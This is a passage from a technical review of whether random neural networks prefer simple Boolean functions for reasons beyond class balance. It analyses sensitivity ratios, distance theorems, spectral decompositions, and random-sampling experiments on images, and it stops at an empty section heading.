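### A network built from logical formulas

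In *Characterising the Inductive Biases of Neural Networks on Boolean Data*, Mingard, Seier and colleagues (2025) instead study a network with discrete weights that corresponds one-to-one with formulas in disjunctive normal form (DNF). A DNF formula joins clauses with OR, and each clause joins input bits, negated or not, with AND. For example, XOR is "(x₁ and not x₂) or (x₂ and not x₁)".

In the thesis *Generalisation & Optimisation in Neural Networks*, Mingard (2025) reports that this network's prior exponentially favors functions with short DNF formulas. The length of the shortest formula also corresponds to the smallest total size of weights that can produce the function.

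DNF length ranks functions very differently from entropy:

| Function | t | Clauses needed | Input bits mentioned |
|---|---|---|---|
| Single-bit function | 64 | 1 | 1 |
| AND of all seven bits | 1 | 1 | 7 |
| Eight ones, no two of them at neighboring inputs | 8 | 8 | 56 |
| Parity (1 if an odd number of bits are 1) | 64 | 64 | 448 |

A prior that strongly favors short DNF formulas would make the single-bit function more probable than the scatter of eight ones, reversing their order under an entropy-only prior. It would also make the single-bit function more probable than parity, although both are perfectly balanced.

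A much smaller model than the one in the thesis shows how such a preference can arise. Each function in this model is two random clauses joined by "or", and each of the seven bits is equally likely to appear in a clause as it is, appear negated, or be absent. There are 3^7 = 2,187 possible clauses and about 4.8 million ordered pairs of clauses. Of these pairs, 1,469 compute "copy the last bit", mostly because "x₇, or x₇ and anything else" is the same as x₇, so when one clause is x₇, the other can take hundreds of forms without changing the result. The function 1001…, which returns 1 when the last two bits agree, has the same t but requires two specific clauses, so only 2 pairs compute it. The single-bit function is therefore about 730 times as likely.

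This explanation may not carry over to ordinary networks, which have continuous weights and hidden units that need not behave like clauses. Still, it shows how a hidden layer could favor structured functions without favoring near-constant ones. The thesis also reports that this network cannot learn functions with long DNF formulas. If ordinary networks behaved the same way, their preference would help only with functions that have short DNF formulas.

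### An experiment that would settle the question

Four inputs are enough for a thorough test because there are only 65,536 Boolean functions of four bits, of which 12,870 are balanced. Mingard and colleagues have already sampled four-input, ten-layer tanh networks heavily enough to observe functions that appear less often than they would if all functions were equally likely. Sorting those samples by t would require no new sampling.

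Consider­ing four-input Boolean functions, 10^8 draws would be enough to compare balanced functions with one another. If every t (the number of input combinations mapped to 1) were equally likely, and all balanced functions were equally likely too, each balanced function would appear about 457 times, with a standard deviation of about 21. Even a 20 percent difference in probability between two functions would stand out. Researchers could measure complexity by the number of logical connectives needed to express a function, which doesn't depend on how they order the inputs.

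With five inputs, there are too many functions to sample them all, but repeats are still informative. If all balanced functions were equally likely, the expected number appearing at least four times in 10^8 draws would be about 0.02. A list of the balanced functions that appear that often would show whether the network favors some of them, and which ones.

The tanh network also provides a check on the analysis. Mingard and colleagues show that every function becomes equally likely in the limit of infinite depth, infinite width and very large weights. Any preference at fixed t should therefore fade as the weights grow. If it doesn't, the sampling or the complexity measure probably contains an error.

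A similar test is possible for the quantum networks that Pointing studied. Pointing distinguished a preference for low entropy from a preference for low complexity by measuring errors after training, rather than by comparing random draws with the same t. With three input bits and the random ReLU encoding, 10^4 draws produced all 256 functions. Comparing how often the 70 balanced functions appeared would show whether that encoding has any preference beyond low entropy.

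Researchers should report results separately for balanced functions that copy one bit, those that combine two bits, and those that depend on three or more. The perceptron's preference is best documented for functions that copy one bit, and a similarly narrow preference in a deep network would explain little about how it learns more complicated functions.

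## Whether random networks give nearby inputs the same label

Typical balanced functions are too rare to appear twice in any sample, which limits what one can learn from counting whole functions. Looking at pairs of inputs avoids this problem, because a few thousand random networks are enough to estimate how often two given inputs get the same label. Under an entropy-only prior, all pairs are equally likely to agree, so a higher rate of agreement for similar inputs would show a preference beyond low entropy.

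### Pairs of inputs in a seven-bit network

Consider the seven-input perceptron with Gaussian weights and no threshold term, for which every t from 0 to 127 is equally likely. Under an entropy-only prior with this distribution of t, any two nonzero inputs agree with probability 2/3. That is the chance that two flips of a coin match when its bias θ is unknown and uniformly distributed:

∫₀¹ [θ² + (1 − θ)²] dθ = 2/3

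In the real perceptron, the chance of agreement depends on the angle between the inputs. ReLU layers then raise it by the correlation map given earlier:

| Pair of inputs | No hidden layer | Two ReLU layers | Eight ReLU layers |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1111111 and 1111110 | 88 percent | 89 percent | 91 percent |
| 1000000 and 1100000 | 75 percent | 79 percent | 86 percent |
| 1000000 and 0100000 | 50 percent | 66 percent | 81 percent |

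Averaged over all pairs of nonzero inputs, the perceptron's rate of agreement is still exactly 2/3, because the share of agreeing pairs in a table depends only on t. Pairs that differ in one bit agree 83 percent of the time on average, so pairs that differ in more bits must average below 2/3.

"Similar" here means close in angle, which is not quite the same as differing in few bits. The inputs 1000000 and 0111111 differ in every bit, while 1000000 and 0100000 differ in only two, but both pairs are at right angles, so the inputs in each pair get the same label half the time.

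Adding layers makes every pair more likely to get the same label and shrinks the differences between pairs. The third pair gets different labels four times as often as the first with no hidden layer, but only twice as often with eight. Depth therefore strengthens the preference for lopsided functions and weakens the tendency to give similar inputs the same label more often than dissimilar ones.

The perceptron alone is weak evidence because it cannot compute most patternless tables. An infinitely wide network with two ReLU layers can produce every table on seven bits. With input bits of −1 and +1 and no threshold terms, flipping one bit changes the label 20.7 percent of the time, while switching to a different input chosen at random changes it 32.7 percent of the time. The two figures would be equal under any prior that depends only on entropy. The strong form of the objection, that the prior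 depends only on entropy, is therefore false for this network, and limits on what the network can compute do not explain the difference.

### Correcting sensitivity for class balance

Most studies of nearby inputs report sensitivity, the average number of single-bit changes to an input that change its label. Low sensitivity can mean that similar inputs share labels, but it can also mean that nearly all inputs do. In a random table with a fraction p of ones, two inputs have different labels with probability close to 2p(1 − p), so the expected sensitivity is

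2p(1 − p) · n

Dividing a function's sensitivity by this number removes the effect of class balance. A ratio of 1 means that neighbors agree no more often than in a random table with the same t. (For seven bits, the exact baseline is larger by a factor of 128/127, which the table below includes.)

| Function on seven bits | t | Sensitivity | Average for random tables with the same t | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|
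| AND of all seven bits | 1 | 0.11 | 0.11 | 1.00 |
| Eight ones, no two of them at neighboring inputs | 8 | 0.88 | 0.83 | 1.06 |
| AND of two bits | 32 | 1.00 | 2.65 | 0.38 |
| Single-bit function | 64 | 1.00 | 3.53 | 0.28 |
| Majority vote of all seven bits | 64 | 2.19 | 3.53 | 0.62 |
| Parity | 64 | 7.00 | 3.53 | 1.98 |

By the ratio, the single-bit function is simpler than the function with eight scattered ones, although its raw sensitivity is higher. For the infinitely wide network above, the ratio is 20.7/32.7 = 0.63, about the same as for a majority vote.

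The correction must use each network's own p. If half of all random networks always output 0 and the other half always output 1, half of all labels are ones even though every network is constant. For a sample of networks, one should divide the average sensitivity by the average of 2p(1 − p)n. Constant functions don't affect this ratio because both quantities are zero for them.

The correction can reverse a conclusion about depth. The following figures are for very wide ReLU networks with 100 input bits of −1 and +1 and no threshold terms:

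| Hidden ReLU layers | Label changes when one bit flips | Label differs for an unrelated input | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 6.4 percent | 50 percent | 0.13 |
| 2 | 6.1 percent | 34 percent | 0.18 |
| 8 | 5.4 percent | 19 percent | 0.29 |
| 100 | 2.0 percent | 2.7 percent | 0.75 |

The ratio rises toward 1 with depth, so very deep ReLU networks increasingly resemble an entropy-only prior, at least judging by pairs of inputs. Raw sensitivity alone would suggest a growing preference for simple functions, because it falls with depth.

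Changing the network can also remove the imbalance. Francazi and colleagues proved that batch normalization after each ReLU makes the classes nearly even. In the same correlation calculation, subtracting each unit's average output after the ReLU makes unrelated inputs disagree half the time. With two layers and 100 bits, flipping one bit then changes the label 8.9 percent of the time. This is 0.18 times the rate for unrelated inputs, the same ratio as without the subtraction, so the agreement between neighbors does not depend on the imbalance at this depth.

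### The distance to the nearest differently labeled input

The best-known theorems about nearby inputs come from De Palma, Kiani and Lloyd (2019), in *Random deep neural networks are biased towards simple functions*. They studied very wide random networks whose n input bits are −1 or +1, and asked how many bits one must flip to change the label of a given input. For ReLU networks and large n, the nearest input with a different label is on average at least about

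√(n / (2π ln n))

flips away. This is 1.9 flips for n = 100, 4.8 for n = 1,000 and 13 for n = 10,000. If someone instead flips randomly chosen bits one after another, the average number of flips before the label changes grows in proportion to n. For a function picked uniformly from all Boolean functions, the corresponding averages are one flip and two flips, whatever the number of inputs.

A heuristic argument in the paper explains both results. If the network's output is scaled to have typical size 1, flipping one of the n input bits changes it by a random amount of typical size 2/√n. After h random flips, the output has moved by about 2√(h/n), so it takes about n/4 flips to cross zero. A search for the nearest input with a different label can instead flip the most effective bit at each step. The largest of n random amounts is about √(2 ln n) times the typical one, so about √(n/(8 ln n))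 flips are enough. The proof replaces the 8 with 2π.

De Palma and colleagues tested both results on networks with up to 10,000 input bits and two hidden layers of n ReLUs, without threshold terms. The measured distance to the nearest differently labeled input matched the formula to within 1.5 percent. Changing the label by flipping random bits took about n/3 flips, somewhat more than the heuristic estimate of n/4. The distance from an input to the nearest differently labeled one was also proportional to the size of the network's output, so inputs with larger outputs were farther from a change of label.

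### Could class imbalance explain these distances?

De Palma and colleagues did not report or control for the class balance of their networks. But the theory of Francazi and colleagues implies that across random wide networks with two ReLU layers, like theirs, the share of inputs labeled 1 is distributed almost uniformly between 0 and 1. The less common label would then cover a quarter of the inputs on average, and it would cover less than 1 percent of them in only about one network in 50.

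Label imbalance this mild cannot produce the distances in the theorem. In a random table where a fraction p of n-bit inputs have the minority label, a typical input has about np minority neighbors one flip away. With n = 100 and p = 1/4, that is 25 neighbors, and even p = 0.01 gives one on average. For n = 1,000, p would have to be around 1 in 40 billion to put the nearest minority input about five flips away, as the theorem requires.

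The preprint of *Random deep neural networks are biased towards simple functions* (2018) includes an exhaustive search that allows a direct comparison. For each number of input bits, the researchers tested 1,000 random inputs, each on a new random network. Under an entropy-only prior with a uniform t, the chance that an input and its n neighbors all have the same label is 2/(n + 2), which gives the last column:

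| Input bits | Inputs with a differently labeled neighbor, random ReLU networks | Same, entropy-only prior |
|---|---|---|
| 50 | 45.4 percent | 96.2 percent |
| 100 | 38.3 percent | 98.0 percent |
| 150 | 29.1 percent | 98.7 percent |

The correction matters more for random flips. Under the same entropy-only prior, a few very lopsided functions raise the average number of flips from 2 to about 13 for n = 1,000. The measured value is still about 25 times larger.

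The theorems hold for any activation function, though the constant factor changes. They therefore cover tanh networks without threshold terms, which always split these inputs evenly between the two classes. The nearest differently labeled input is still at a distance proportional to √(n/ln n), but the constant can be very small for deep tanh networks with large weights, so the effect may disappear for realistic n.

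Limits on what the networks can compute still partly explain the experimental results. A network with 100 inputs and two layers of 100 units has about 20,000 weights, far too few to produce most labelings of its 2^100 possible inputs. This explanation does not apply to the theorems, which concern the limit of infinite width.

### What kind of structure this is

The single-bit function fails De Palma and colleagues' first test because every input has a neighbor with a different label. It passes their second test because it takes about n/2 random flips to reach the bit it copies. Parity fails both tests. De Palma and colleagues conclude that parity is exponentially unlikely in n, despite its short description, and that simple functions are not necessarily likely.

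A majority vote passes both tests. For large n, changing its result requires flipping about 0.4√n input bits on average. Typical functions of these wide networks therefore resemble votes among many bits more than rules about a few. This structure goes beyond class balance, but it differs from the preference for single-bit functions found in small perceptrons.

De Palma and colleagues also trained 400 networks to tell odd from even handwritten digits in images of 784 black-or-white pixels. For random strings of pixels, changing a trained network's label still took about as many pixel flips as the formula for random networks predicts, 4.3. Real digits took many more. In a related test, correctly classified test images took 10.5 flips on average and misclassified ones 2.3. Training thus made labels more stable around the data but left them about as stable as before around random strings.

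### Patterns of different degree

Yang and Salman (2019), in *A Fine-Grained Spectral Perspective on Neural Networks*, used a method that separates class balance from other structure. Any function of n bits, each written as −1 or +1, is a weighted sum of products of those bits. A product's degree is the number of bits in it. The degree-0 product is a constant, the degree-1 products are the single bits, and a product of k bits is their parity. The constant term shifts a network's outputs toward one label, while the other terms determine how the outputs vary between inputs.

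Yang and Salman calculated how much of the variance of an infinitely wide random network's output comes from each degree. In a seven-input network with two ReLU layers and sizable threshold terms, the constant part accounted for more than 80 percent. When they repeated the 2018 sampling experiment with 10,000 ReLU networks of this kind, one function appeared in more than 10 percent of the draws. They attribute the simplicity bias that Valle Pérez and colleagues observed to the dominance of the constant part. This explanation is close to the objection about class balance.

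The variance left after removing the constant part also has a clear structure. For the networks that De Palma and colleagues tested, which have no threshold terms, Yang and Salman's formula for large n attributes about 49 percent of the variance to the constant part, 30 percent to single bits and 21 percent to all higher degrees. Single bits therefore account for about 60 percent of the remainder. In a random table on 100 bits, their share would be practically zero.

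Yang and Salman also studied networks with erf units, which have an S-shaped activation function close to tanh. Without threshold terms, these networks give each label to exactly half the inputs, and the constant part is zero. With moderate weights and few layers, most of the variance came from single bits, so neighboring inputs usually got the same label. Yet these networks repeated functions much less often than ReLU networks did, because the variance was spread over seven bits instead of concentrated in the constant part. When the classes are balanced, a strong preference for structure can therefore fail to show up in a plot of how often each function appears.

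Not all random networks have this preference. With large weights and 32 layers, the erf network became equally likely to compute any function that gives opposite inputs opposite labels. Yang and Salman proved only a weak general rule for fully connected networks. Among products of even degree, one of higher degree never gets more variance than one of lower degree, and the same holds among products of odd degree. The rule is weak because it also allows all the products in each group to get equal variance.

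Jonasson, Steif and Zetterqvist (2023), in *Noise Sensitivity and Stability of Deep Neural Networks for Binary Classification*, proved a similar result for units that output only −1 or +1. They flipped each input bit independently with a small probability. The flips rarely change the label if the number of layers stays bounded as n grows, but if the number of layers grows with n, the labels before and after the flips become practically uncorrelated. This is one of the few results in this literature that class balance cannot affect. They measured noise sensitivity with a covariance, which subtracts the agreement that imbalance alone would produce. The networks also have no threshold terms, so they are exactly balanced when the last step is the usual weighted sum.

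Depth can therefore weaken agreement between neighbors in two ways. Deep ReLU networks approach constant functions, while deep networks of the kind Jonasson and colleagues studied stay balanced but become erratic. According to *Spectral complexity of deep neural networks* (2024), infinitely wide networks with inputs on a sphere become constant and smooth, nearly constant with isolated spikes, or increasingly chaotic, depending on the activation function. ReLU networks are the spiky type, which fits the ratio of 0.75 after 100 layers, since isolated spikes in a nearly constant function resemble a few scattered 1s in a table of 0s.

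### Transformers and LSTMs

Bhattamishra, Patel and colleagues (2022), in *Simplicity Bias in Transformers and their Ability to Learn Sparse Boolean Functions*, measured the sensitivity of random Transformers and random LSTMs. LSTMs read a sequence one position at a time and keep a running memory. The researchers drew 75 to 1,000 random networks of each design, mostly with 20-bit inputs, and divided sensitivity by the number of input bits. On this scale, a typical function picked uniformly at random has a sensitivity of 1/2.

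With weights drawn uniformly between −10 and 10, most Transformers had very low sensitivity. LSTMs had higher sensitivity, but still below 1/2. With the smaller weights that engineers normally use, both had low sensitivity, with Transformers lower on average. Under uniform sampling, adding layers made both more sensitive. Transformers became less sensitive as their width or the input length increased, while LSTMs stayed quite sensitive even on 200-bit inputs. Bhattamishra and colleagues suggest that random Transformers behave like simplified ones that attend to a single position at a time, which can compute only functions of low sensitivity.

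They did not control for class balance in these comparisons. For 200,000 networks with seven inputs, they found that entropy and sensitivity were correlated, but they did not compare sensitivity among networks with the same entropy. They point out that a function can have maximum entropy and low sensitivity, as the single-bit function does. However, a standard inequality requires sensitivity, on their scale, to be at least 4p(1 − p)/n. A balanced function with 20 inputs therefore scores at least 0.05, and any network that scores lower must assign one label more often than the other. The lowest scores are therefore evidence of imbalance. Testing whether Transformers also make neighbors agree more often than chance would require the ratio of sensitivity to 2p(1 − p).

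One of their findings avoids this problem because it concerns parity, which is perfectly balanced, giving each label to half of all inputs. Among 10 million random LSTMs with five input bits, about 1 in 30,000 computed parity. Even if every LSTM had computed a balanced function, that is more than 10,000 times the rate expected if all balanced functions were equally likely. Some of this excess may arise because such a small LSTM cannot compute every balanced function. The rest shows a preference for a structured function in which inputs that differ by one bit always get different labels. None of 10 million random Transformers computed parity.

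### Frequency, polynomial order and compressibility

*Neural Redshift* extends the question to networks with continuous inputs and outputs. Most of its measurements use random networks with two input coordinates, evaluated on a 64 × 64 grid, so each network's outputs form a grayscale image. The first measure of complexity splits the image into waves and averages their frequencies, weighted by strength. The second splits it into polynomials and averages their orders, weighted the same way. The third uses Lempel-Ziv compression.

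ReLU networks had low complexity by all three measures, with one to six layers and weights up to ten times their usual size. With tanh, Gaussian or sine units, complexity rose sharply with depth and weight size. Residual connections, which add a layer's input to its output, lowered complexity, while multiplying internal signals together raised it. Width made no difference. A network built without a bias toward any frequency produced pictures that looked like white noise. These comparisons show that a low-frequency bias depends on the choice of components and is not inherent in neural networks.

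*Neural Redshift* did not control for class balance, which is undefined here because the outputs are numbers rather than labels. The closest equivalent is a constant added to the whole picture. The definition in the paper's appendix includes this constant in the total strength of the waves, so a large one would lower the score without making the picture smoother. The formula in the main text leaves it out. An added constant does not affect the compression measure, which first divides the range between the lowest and highest output into ten levels. The measures agreed closely, so an added constant probably does not explain the main result. But a picture that is flat except for a few spikes would still compress well, as a lopsided table does.

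Researchers could settle this by splitting each network's outputs at their median, so that exactly half of the grid points get each label, and counting how often neighboring points have different labels.

The same study had 1,000 untrained copies of the language model GPT-2 each generate 100 tokens, always choosing the most likely one. The sequences were quite compressible, more so with ReLUs than with tanh or sine units. But a sequence that repeats one token, the equivalent of a constant function, is also compressible, and Li and colleagues later found that untrained transformers are often biased toward particular tokens. Compressibility alone therefore does not show that these models tend to produce patterned sequences rather than repetitive ones.

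### Recent work on the measures

Work from 2025 and 2026 has refined these measures more than it has repeated them on untrained networks with class balance held fixed. Chang, Wang and Sun (2025), in *A Modern Look at Simplicity Bias in Image Classification Tasks*, argue that measures based on changes in output cannot distinguish a complex model from a simple one whose outputs are large. They instead divide a model's sensitivity to coarse, low-frequency features of an image by its sensitivity to fine detail. When they made the activation function of a trained image model gradually smoother, the older measure stayed between 0.31 and 0.32, while their ratio rose from 1.59 to 2.42. Converting outputs to labels avoids the problem of scale but makes the measure depend on class balance, so both kinds of measure need suitable normalization.

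*Do Deep Networks Forget Initialization?* (2026) warns that frequency, sensitivity and other notions of simplicity are not equivalent. It also argues that the noise in ordinary training can erase some of the structure a network has at the start, so even well-controlled measurements of random networks may not hold for trained ones.

Giving nearby inputs the same label also helps only when the task usually requires it. In *Do We Always Need the Simplicity Bias?*, Teney, Jiang and colleagues (2025) used an algorithm to design activation functions for particular data sets. In image classification, where similar pictures usually have the same label, the new activation functions did hardly better than ReLUs. On 16 tabular data sets, where a small change such as a different day of the week can change the answer abruptly, ordinary ReLU networks often did worse than decision trees. Networks with the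 new activation functions learned more complex functions and did as well as the trees.

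## Training on targets that need more than the base rate

A learner with an entropy-only prior can't do better than chance on a target with equal numbers of ones and zeros. Training experiments can therefore test the objection about class balance only if their targets are balanced. The simple targets in the main experiment of Mingard and colleagues' 2025 paper were almost certainly unbalanced. Better evidence comes from a few smaller experiments with balanced targets and from random networks that happen to fit balanced sets of images.

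### Two networks with different priors

To show that the prior matters for learning, Mingard and colleagues needed a network whose prior they could change. They used the ten-layer tanh networks from their sampling experiments because these networks' preference for simple functions weakens as the weights grow, whereas that of ReLU networks hardly depends on the size of the weights. In a tanh network with large weights, small differences between inputs grow from layer to layer until the outputs for different inputs are almost unrelated. Mingard and colleagues compared weight scales of 1 and 8, where the scale sets the standard deviation of the initial weights.

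For each target function on seven bits, they chose 64 of the 128 inputs at random, trained the network until it labeled all 64 correctly, and counted its errors on the other 64. They repeated this from 1,000 random initializations. For comparison, they included an unbiased learner, which picks at random among the functions that fit the training data. As expected, it performed at chance on the other 64 inputs.

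The scale-1 network made few errors on the simplest targets and more as K_LZ rose. The scale-8 network did much worse on the simple targets, and both networks did poorly on the most complex ones. The function that the scale-1 network found most often was usually simpler than the target, while the scale-8 network typically found functions more complex than the target.

### The prior over complexity

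The poor performance at scale 8 may seem odd, because random networks at that scale still strongly prefer simple functions. But complex functions are so numerous that this preference isn't enough. To take their number into account, Mingard and colleagues add up the probabilities of all functions with the same complexity:

P(K) = Σ P(f), summed over all functions f of complexity K

The number of functions with complexity K grows roughly like 2^K. If the probability of each function, P(f), falls like 2^−K, the two trends cancel and the total probability at each complexity, P(K), is flat. If P(f) falls only like 2^(−0.9K), P(K) grows like 2^(0.1K), so functions that are 100 bits more complex are together about 1,000 times as likely. A slightly weaker preference for simple functions can therefore change what a typical random network computes.

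P(K) was nearly flat at scale 1 but heavily tilted toward complex functions at scale 8. Each of the very simplest functions had an estimated probability of 3 × 10^−14 at scale 8, so it would take about 45 training labels for one of them to outweigh the patternless functions that fit by luck. Somewhat more complex targets would need more than the 64 labels available.

In another experiment, Mingard and colleagues discarded every learned function whose complexity exceeded a chosen limit. This made even the unbiased learner useful. Its error was lowest when the limit equaled the target's complexity, and grew roughly linearly as the limit rose further. The scale-1 network's error barely changed above that point, because the network rarely finds very complex functions. With 100 training labels, the scale-1 network's solutions had a K_LZ below about 70 and the scale-8 network's were above it, with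 little overlap.

### Predicting what training finds

Bayes' rule multiplies the prior by the likelihood, which is the probability that a function fits the training data. A function that is wrong on a fraction ε of all inputs fits m randomly chosen training examples with probability about (1 − ε)^m. With 128 possible inputs and m = 64, a function with one wrong output fits about 61 percent of the time, one with ten wrong outputs fits about 0.5 percent of the time, and one that is wrong on half the inputs almost never fits.

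Mingard and colleagues combined this with the prior over complexity to predict how complex the learned function would be:

P(K | S) ∝ P(K) · ⟨(1 − ε)^m⟩

Here S is the training set, and the angle brackets mean an average over the five most accurate functions of complexity K. The first factor depends only on the network, and the second only on the target and the amount of data. To find accurate functions, the researchers checked every table that differs from the target in up to five digits, and sampled from those that differ in more.

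They then trained 1,000 networks for each combination of target, weight scale and training-set size. The predicted distribution of complexity matched the measured one well at both weight scales, even though the formula does not model gradient descent. Averaging over one or fifty functions instead of five made little difference.

This is good evidence that the prior largely determines how complex the learned functions are, but it doesn't show what kind of simple function the prior favors. The formula takes the measured P(K) as given, and it would work equally well if every simple function in the prior were simple only because it was nearly constant.

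### How lopsided the simple targets were

The 2025 paper doesn't state the class balance of its targets, but Mingard and colleagues describe in their 2023 preprint how they chose the targets. For each number of ones from 0 to 64, they generated a million tables with that many ones in random positions. They then grouped the tables by K_LZ and picked one target from each group. They acknowledge that this procedure strongly favors low-entropy functions.

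Random placement almost never produces a pattern, so a table made this way can have a low K_LZ only if it has few ones. The chance that a million random balanced tables included a single-bit function, or anything nearly as simple, is negligible. One can therefore estimate a target's class balance from its complexity:

| K_LZ of the target | Likely number of ones | Error rate from always guessing 0 |
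|---|---|---|
| 31.5 | 2 to 5 | 2 to 4 percent |
| 66.5 | about 10 | about 8 percent |
| 101.5 | about 20 | about 16 percent |
| 143.5 | 45 to 64 | 35 to 50 percent |

The complexity axis in this experiment thus largely measures class balance. An entropy-only prior would also produce few errors on the simplest targets and chance performance on the most complex. When a target's 1s are in random positions, no learner can do better on average than always predicting the more common label, so the scale-1 network's low error on these targets can't be evidence of a preference for structure.

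The comparison of weight scales has the same problem. The preprint also plots how often random networks produce each entropy, and the scale-8 networks were much closer to random tables than the scale-1 networks by this measure too. Larger weights weakened both the preference for lopsided functions and any preference for structure, so either change could explain the worse results on lopsided targets.

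Class balance may also explain why the scale-1 network often learned something simpler than the target. If a target has two ones, about a quarter of training sets contain neither. The constant function then fits the data perfectly, and a network biased toward constant functions will probably learn it.

### Balanced Boolean targets

For a further set of experiments, Mingard and colleagues avoided low-entropy targets by repeating a short string until it filled the table. The preprint describes the results for the scale-1 network as follows:

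| Balanced target | Input bits | Training labels | Performance on unseen inputs |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0011 repeated (copies the next-to-last bit) | 5 | 16 of 32 | Good |
| 1001 repeated (1 when the last two bits agree) | 5 | 16 of 32 | Rather poor |
| Parity of all bits | 5 | 16 of 32 | Worse than chance |
| 1001 repeated | 7 | 100 of 128 | Good |
| Parity of all bits | 7 | 100 of 128 | Good |

The three good results contradict the strong form of the objection, at least for trained networks. An entropy-only learner trained on 100 labels of a balanced seven-bit target would get about half of the remaining 28 right, or slightly fewer.

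The results for five bits also fit the idea that a function needs roughly log₂(1/P(f)) balanced labels to become more likely than patternless alternatives. The table 1001… never appeared in 10^8 random draws. If its probability is below 10^−8, it needs at least 26 labels, and the network had only 16. The single-bit function needs no more than 16 if random networks compute it at least once in about 65,000 draws. The calculation is rough because some rival functions that fit the data also have structure.

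This evidence is much more limited than the main experiment's. It covers only a handful of targets, and the five-bit tests used one fixed training set per target. The two system sizes also differ in the share of inputs that were labeled, 50 percent versus 78 percent. Repeating the 1,000-initialization experiment with balanced targets that vary in how many bits they depend on would be a much better test, and it would require changing only the list of targets.

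### Whether training follows the prior

Good results after training are evidence about the prior only if gradient descent finds each function about as often as the prior implies. In 2019, Mingard and colleagues tested this on a network with seven inputs and two hidden layers of 40 units. They trained it on 32 examples of a relatively simple Boolean function, using stochastic gradient descent with batches of eight, and stopped as soon as it labeled all 32 correctly. They also drew random weights repeatedly and kept the networks that fit the same examples without any training. Most of the functions they found had similar probabilities under both methods.

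The researchers explain this informally. The functions occupy regions of weight space whose sizes differ by many orders of magnitude. If gradient descent is more likely to reach larger regions, it will usually find the functions that random sampling finds. This would explain rough agreement between the two methods, but not the close proportionality the researchers observed, for which they had no formal theory.

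The test covers a single target, whose class balance is not reported. Random networks must fit this target fairly often, or the sampling would have taken too long. If its 32 training labels were evenly split, they would be one of about 601 million arrangements of 16 ones and 16 zeros, all equally likely under any entropy-only prior. Under such a prior, random sampling would need at least 601 million draws, on average, for each network that fit. So either the labels were lopsided or the network strongly favored the target's structure. We can't tell which from the published description.

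The preprint also compares ordinary trained networks with an approximation of the exact Bayesian calculation for very wide networks. For the approximation, the researchers trained only the last layer of a network with 16,384 units per layer. The learned functions closely matched those of ordinary trained networks in complexity, with training sets of 32, 64 and 100 labels. But the targets had K_LZ scores of 31.5, 66.5 and 101.5, so if they came from the same generator, they were lopsided too. The match shows that training and the prior similarly favor simple functions, but it doesn't show that they agree about balanced ones.

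### Random networks that fit images

Standard image datasets avoid the problem of lopsided targets because their classes are about equally common. In 2025, Mingard and colleagues trained tanh networks to sort 1,000 MNIST digits and 5,000 CIFAR-10 photographs into ten classes. Error on new images rose with the weight scale and, at large scales, with depth. A preference for one class can't directly help with ten equally common ones, so these results are better evidence that some other part of the prior matters. However, large weights in a deep network also change how gradient descent behaves, so the evidence isn't conclusive.

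One can remove gradient descent entirely by applying the same random sampling to images and testing the networks that happen to fit. Peleg and Hein (2024) call this method "guess and check" in *Bias of Stochastic Gradient Descent or the Architecture*. They compared the resulting networks with ones trained by stochastic gradient descent, without data augmentation, weight decay or other common aids to generalization. Both kinds of network had to label every training image correctly.

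The method is feasible only for very small problems, so Peleg and Hein used two classes and at most 32 training images. The random networks did worse on new images than the trained ones did. Making the networks wider helped the trained ones but not the random ones, and making them deeper hurt the random ones overall. Peleg and Hein argue that an earlier study reached the opposite conclusion because of how it initialized its networks and normalized the loss.

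They also note that, with few training samples, random networks can favor constant predictions so strongly that they do worse than a random function. An entropy-only prior would do worse than a random function for any number of evenly split labels. With 32 such labels, a function picked uniformly at random fits once in 4.3 billion draws, but one from the flat entropy-only prior fits only once in about 20 billion. A network that fits evenly split labels much more often than a uniformly random function favors the structure of the data. No entropy-only prior can fit the 32 labels more often than once in 601 million draws, so publishing how often random networks fit them would itself test the objection.

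Pakman, Kreimer and Berchenko extended the comparison to larger training sets in *Revisiting the Volume Hypothesis*. They trained small convolutional networks in which every weight is either +1 or −1 on 30, 300 or 600 images from MNIST or Fashion-MNIST, a set of clothing images. Each training set had the same number of images from each of ten classes.

Guess and check is hopeless at this size. A patternless function would fit 300 ten-class labels once in 10^300 draws. Instead, Pakman and colleagues used the Wang-Landau algorithm, which physicists developed to count the states of a system at each energy. Here it estimates how many weight settings give each combination of training and test accuracy:

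- The algorithm starts from one setting of the weights and proposes flipping the signs of a few of them.
- It usually accepts moves to combinations of accuracy that it currently estimates to be rare, and often rejects moves to common ones.
- After each step, it raises its estimate for the current combination, which makes a return less likely.
- Once it visits all combinations about equally often, the accumulated estimates show how common each one really is.

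The researchers could then read off the most common test accuracy among all weight settings that fit the training images perfectly. This is what random sampling would almost always produce if one could wait long enough. The results for their basic network, compared with gradient descent on the full training set, were:

| Training images | MNIST, random | MNIST, gradient descent | Fashion-MNIST, random | Fashion-MNIST, gradient descent |
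|---|---|---|---|---|
| 30 | 28.5 percent | 58.7 percent | 31.7 percent | 58.8 percent |
| 300 | 66.6 percent | 83.2 percent | 62.1 percent | 76.5 percent |
| 600 | 75.0 percent | 88.5 percent | 67.3 percent | 76.4 percent |

The ten-class equivalent of an entropy-only prior would score about 10 percent in every row, because it gives each new image the same chance of belonging to each class. Random networks scored about three times that with three training images per class. With 600 images, all three network designs reached between 66 and 77 percent. Neither a training method nor the preference for lopsided functions could have contributed to these scores, so they are strong evidence that a network's prior contains useful structure beyond class balance.

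The result doesn't show how much of that structure comes from preferences among functions and how much from limits on what the networks can compute. The basic network has 75,958 binary weights, and about 33,000 bits are enough to specify any labeling of the 10,000 test images, so simple counting doesn't establish such limits. But many weight settings compute the same function, so the network may still be unable to produce most labelings. Convolution and pooling are also particularly suited to images, so fully connected networks might do worse.

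Gradient descent also helps. With 30 MNIST training images, it beat the random networks by 30 percentage points. Pakman and colleagues emphasize that this gap generally shrinks as the training set grows, and suggest that the training method matters most when data are scarce. They use this to reconcile Peleg and Hein's results with another group's finding that random networks do about as well as trained ones on larger data sets.

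The gap shrinks partly because of how it is measured. With 30 MNIST images, the basic random network made 1.7 times as many errors as the trained one, and with 600 it made 2.2 times as many, so by this measure the advantage of gradient descent grew. On Fashion-MNIST, the ratio fell from 1.7 to 1.4. The experiments support a substantial role for the prior in every case, but they don't show that the training method becomes unimportant with more data.

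### Changing the preferred class balance

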